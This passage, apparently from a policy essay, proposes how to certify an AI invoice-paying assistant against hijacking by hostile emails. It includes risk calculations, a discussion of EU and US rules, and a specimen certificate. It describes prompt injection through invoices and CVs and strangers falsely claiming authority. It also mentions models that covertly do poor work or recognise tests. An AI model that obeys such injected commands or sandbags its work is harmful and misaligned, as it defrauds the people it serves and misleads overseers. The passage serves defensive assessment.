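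Developers would look for the easiest points to gain, and these would probably come from filters. In that test, Anthropic's probes stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas OpenAI could not find the exact cause of GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work. A developer in OpenAI's position could recover the lost points by adding a filter, without explaining the misbehaviour.

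Certifiers could stop this by using the lower of the two scores instead of an average, but the buyer still wouldn't know which weakness the number reflected.

A certifier could avoid that problem by reporting the results of a behavioural audit separately from the results of attacks. For attacks, the report would give the success rate by each route, the number of attempts allowed, and the safeguards running. Most leading models could get such a report today because it needs no overall pass mark, though a certifier could set a minimum for each finding. Anthropic's system cards already contain much of this information.

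This gives developers a reason to work on both, since a good result on one no longer hides a bad result on the other. A salesman could still quote only the better result. A developer could also train its model on the certifier's published attacks, so the certifier should include new attacks written for the version under test.

Another way to game separate findings is to record a failure under the heading where it does less damage. Accepting a stranger's unverifiable claim of authority, for example, could count against either a model's alignment or its resistance to hijacking, so the certifier should decide where each test belongs before seeing the results. If a model recognized someone as an outsider and obeyed anyway, the certifier should record the failure under both.

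### The same model in two deployments

The remaining rule is to certify only a named deployment against a named threat model. The invoice assistant shows why a certifier might prefer this rule.

Suppose that a hostile email makes the assistant pay a fraudster 0.2 per cent of the time, and that the firm receives 100 such emails a month. The rate is illustrative and does not come from tests of any real assistant. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a month is

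1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18 per cent

and in a year, after 1,200 emails, it is

1 − 0.998^1,200 ≈ 91 per cent

The firm should expect 1,200 × 0.002 = 2.4 successful attacks a year. If each one takes the full 5,000 dollars that the assistant may pay, the expected loss is 12,000 dollars a year.

The firm would still lose 1,000 dollars a month on average if the attempts were not independent, but its risk could be very different. Suppose that one hostile email in 500 always works and the others never do, and that each month a fraudster picks one email at random and sends it 100 times. The chance of losing any money in a given month falls from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but any loss would be 500,000 dollars. The firm could probably survive losing 5,000 dollars a few times a year, but a single loss of half a million might ruin it. Both calculations are too optimistic if the fraudster has practised on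 another copy of the assistant and sends only emails that work.

Now suppose the firm pays only approved accounts, and an employee must phone the supplier before approving a new one. The fraudster then gets paid only if the employee skips the call. The table assumes that each wrongly approved account receives one payment before somebody notices.

| Deployment | Emails that hijack the model | Chance of a fraudulent payment in a month | Chance in a year | Expected loss in a year |
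|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays any account | 0.2% | 18% | 91% | $12,000 |
| Approved accounts only; employees skip 2% of calls | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5% | $240 |
| Approved accounts only; employees skip half the calls | 0.2% | 10% | 70% | $6,000 |

The model is the same in every row, and attackers hijack it 2.4 times a year on average. A certificate that covered only the model would be the same for a firm that expects to lose $240 a year as for one that expects to lose $12,000.

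If certifiers judged only deployments, no model would pass or fail on its own. The firm that makes its verification calls might pass today, while the firm that pays any account would not. Companies would have a strong reason to build controls outside the model, where they can do the most to prevent payment fraud. But developers would have less reason to make models resistant to hijacking, and there may be no good outside control for work such as drafting contracts.

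The easiest way to game this rule is to define the threat narrowly, for example as a fraudster who sends one email and gives up. A firm could also make every phone call during assessment week and then stop. A salesman could show one customer's certificate to another customer whose payment software accepts any account. A certifier who checked only payments might also miss a model that was deliberately doing poor work, because the money would still go to the right place.

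Assessing every firm's set-up separately would be expensive. The developer or vendor could instead get a standard configuration certified, and each customer would then only have to show that its set-up matches. It is probably best for a certifier to report separate findings on the model's default behaviour and its resistance to hijacking, then use both as evidence about a particular deployment.

### What current and proposed rules require

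*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, could support a certificate like this. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the systems' technical measures must address inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The article does not mention prompt injection by name, but a hidden command in an invoice seems to fit both descriptions. The lie about a bank account is also an input designed to cause a mistake, but it fits less naturally because the examples given, "adversarial examples or model evasion", usually mean technical manipulation. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) does name indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, but the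 code is voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so one successful hijacking would not automatically put a company in breach. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, likewise treats the strength of a system's security as a matter of context in its compliance guide, *Article 15*. The guide gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Act's Article 15 sets no acceptable attack success rate, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the provisions and hoped future standards would address them.

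Those standards are one reason the rules are late. Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The National Law Review reports that the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

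Article 15 would probably not apply to the invoice assistant even then. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and paying invoices does not obviously fall under any of these. If the firm used the same model to screen job applicants, the article would probably apply, and an applicant who hid instructions in a CV would be the kind of third party it describes.

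#### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow its safety and security chapter to comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from highly capable models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU's AI Office was to start enforcing those rules in August 2026.

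The Code lists misalignment and weak security separately among possible sources of systemic risk, which is close to reporting them as two findings. It puts "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" among a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. It puts "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and a lack of infrastructure security in another group, along with the tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it.

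Hijacking does not clearly belong to either group. In the invoice case, the stranger does not break into anyone's infrastructure and has no need to remove a guardrail, because the assistant is supposed to pay invoices. Developers who sign the Code must test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, but the Code's examples are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Its security commitment covers the theft of models and unauthorised access to them. A developer could therefore do everything the Code describes without testing how its model handles hostile email, unless it concluded that such email could create a systemic risk. Fraud against one firm would be far too small to count as a systemic risk, but an attack that worked on thousands of firms at once might.

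Some of the Code's methods would still be useful in a certificate. For attacks aimed at stealing a model, it describes a capable outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros, and existing infrastructure for a major cyberattack, but no access to the target. A certifier could describe hijackers just as precisely. The Code also has developers list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of these conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools, or if better test methods cast doubt on the old results. For their most capable models, they normally have to update it at least every six months.

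The Code generally requires outside evaluators, but a developer that searches for qualified ones and finds none may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. The EU can also evaluate models itself, though it has few people to do so. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU was gaining the power to demand access to frontier models while its evaluation unit had 36 staff. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the Code's drafting had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

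#### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as its employees.

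The testing would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other key risks to national security. Hijacking is not listed, so testers would have a clear reason to examine it only where it could lead to one of these risks, such as an attacker using a hijacked agent to break into other systems. The threshold for government action might also be high. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). At 5,000 dollars per payment, a fraudster would need 200,000 payments to reach a billion dollars in damage.

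Even so, the proposal could improve on current practice. Licensed testers would be more independent than developers who grade their own models, and evaluators with inside access could try attacks themselves, whereas METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's argument that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Holding a certificate should not protect it either. If certificates protected developers from liability for careless design, developers would have an even stronger reason to look for an easy certifier.

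None of this is law yet, but the Massachusetts Senate has passed a narrower measure that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks this provision, and both chambers must agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### A specimen certificate

A certificate for the invoice assistant could fit on one page. In this example, the firm pays only approved accounts, and all the results are invented.

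| Item | What the certificate would state |
|---|---|
| Claim | At this firm, the assistant can send money only to accounts that an employee has approved, and no more than 5,000 dollars at a time. This is not a claim that nobody can hijack the model. |
| Deployment covered | The named versions of the model and payment software. The assistant can read the firm's inbox and order payments, and has no other tools. |
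| Threat model | An expert fraudster who can send any number of emails and practise on a copy of the assistant for two months, but has no login to the firm's systems and no accomplice there. |
| Evidence on the deployment | The payment software rejected all 10,000 test orders to unlisted accounts. In 200 fake requests to approve an account, employees skipped the phone call four times. |
| Evidence on the model's default behaviour | Results of an independent behavioural audit, with the share of sessions in which the model seemed to recognise a test. |
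| Evidence on the model's resistance | Attacks written for this version succeeded in 10 of 5,000 attempts, and in 3 of 40 scenarios. Nine of the ten imitated the firm or a supplier, and one was a plain command from an outsider. |
| Exclusions | Leaked information, stolen logins, dishonest employees, wrong payments to approved suppliers, and any use of the model for other work. |
| Remaining risk | The managing director accepts the risk that an employee will approve a fraudster's account without phoning the supplier. |
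| Expiry | Six months after the date of issue. |
| Triggers for retesting | A new version of the model or payment software; a new tool; a fraudulent payment or a near miss; a published attack that hijacks the model more than once in 100 attempts; or employees skipping more than 5 per cent of calls in a monthly check. |

The claim does not contain the word "aligned". It includes evidence from the behavioural audit because the firm also relies on the assistant for things the payment software can't check, such as whether it reports problems honestly. If the audit found that the assistant was secretly doing poor work, the firm could reject it even though the firm's money was safe.

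The test of the employees matters more than the 10,000 rejected payments, because engineers can also inspect the rule in the payment software, while only a test can show how often busy employees skip the phone call. They skipped 4 calls in 200, or 2 per cent, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be about 5 per cent. At that rate the firm's expected loss would be 600 dollars a year instead of 240, which is still small. If the same assistant could pay 5 million dollars at a time, the expected loss would be 600,000 dollars a year, and the certifier should demand a much larger test or a second employee's approval.

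The certifier would also need to learn when a trigger occurs. The firm can report its own near misses and new tools, but its contract should require the developer to announce each new version of the model before the assistant starts using it. The certificate should lapse if the developer fails to do so.
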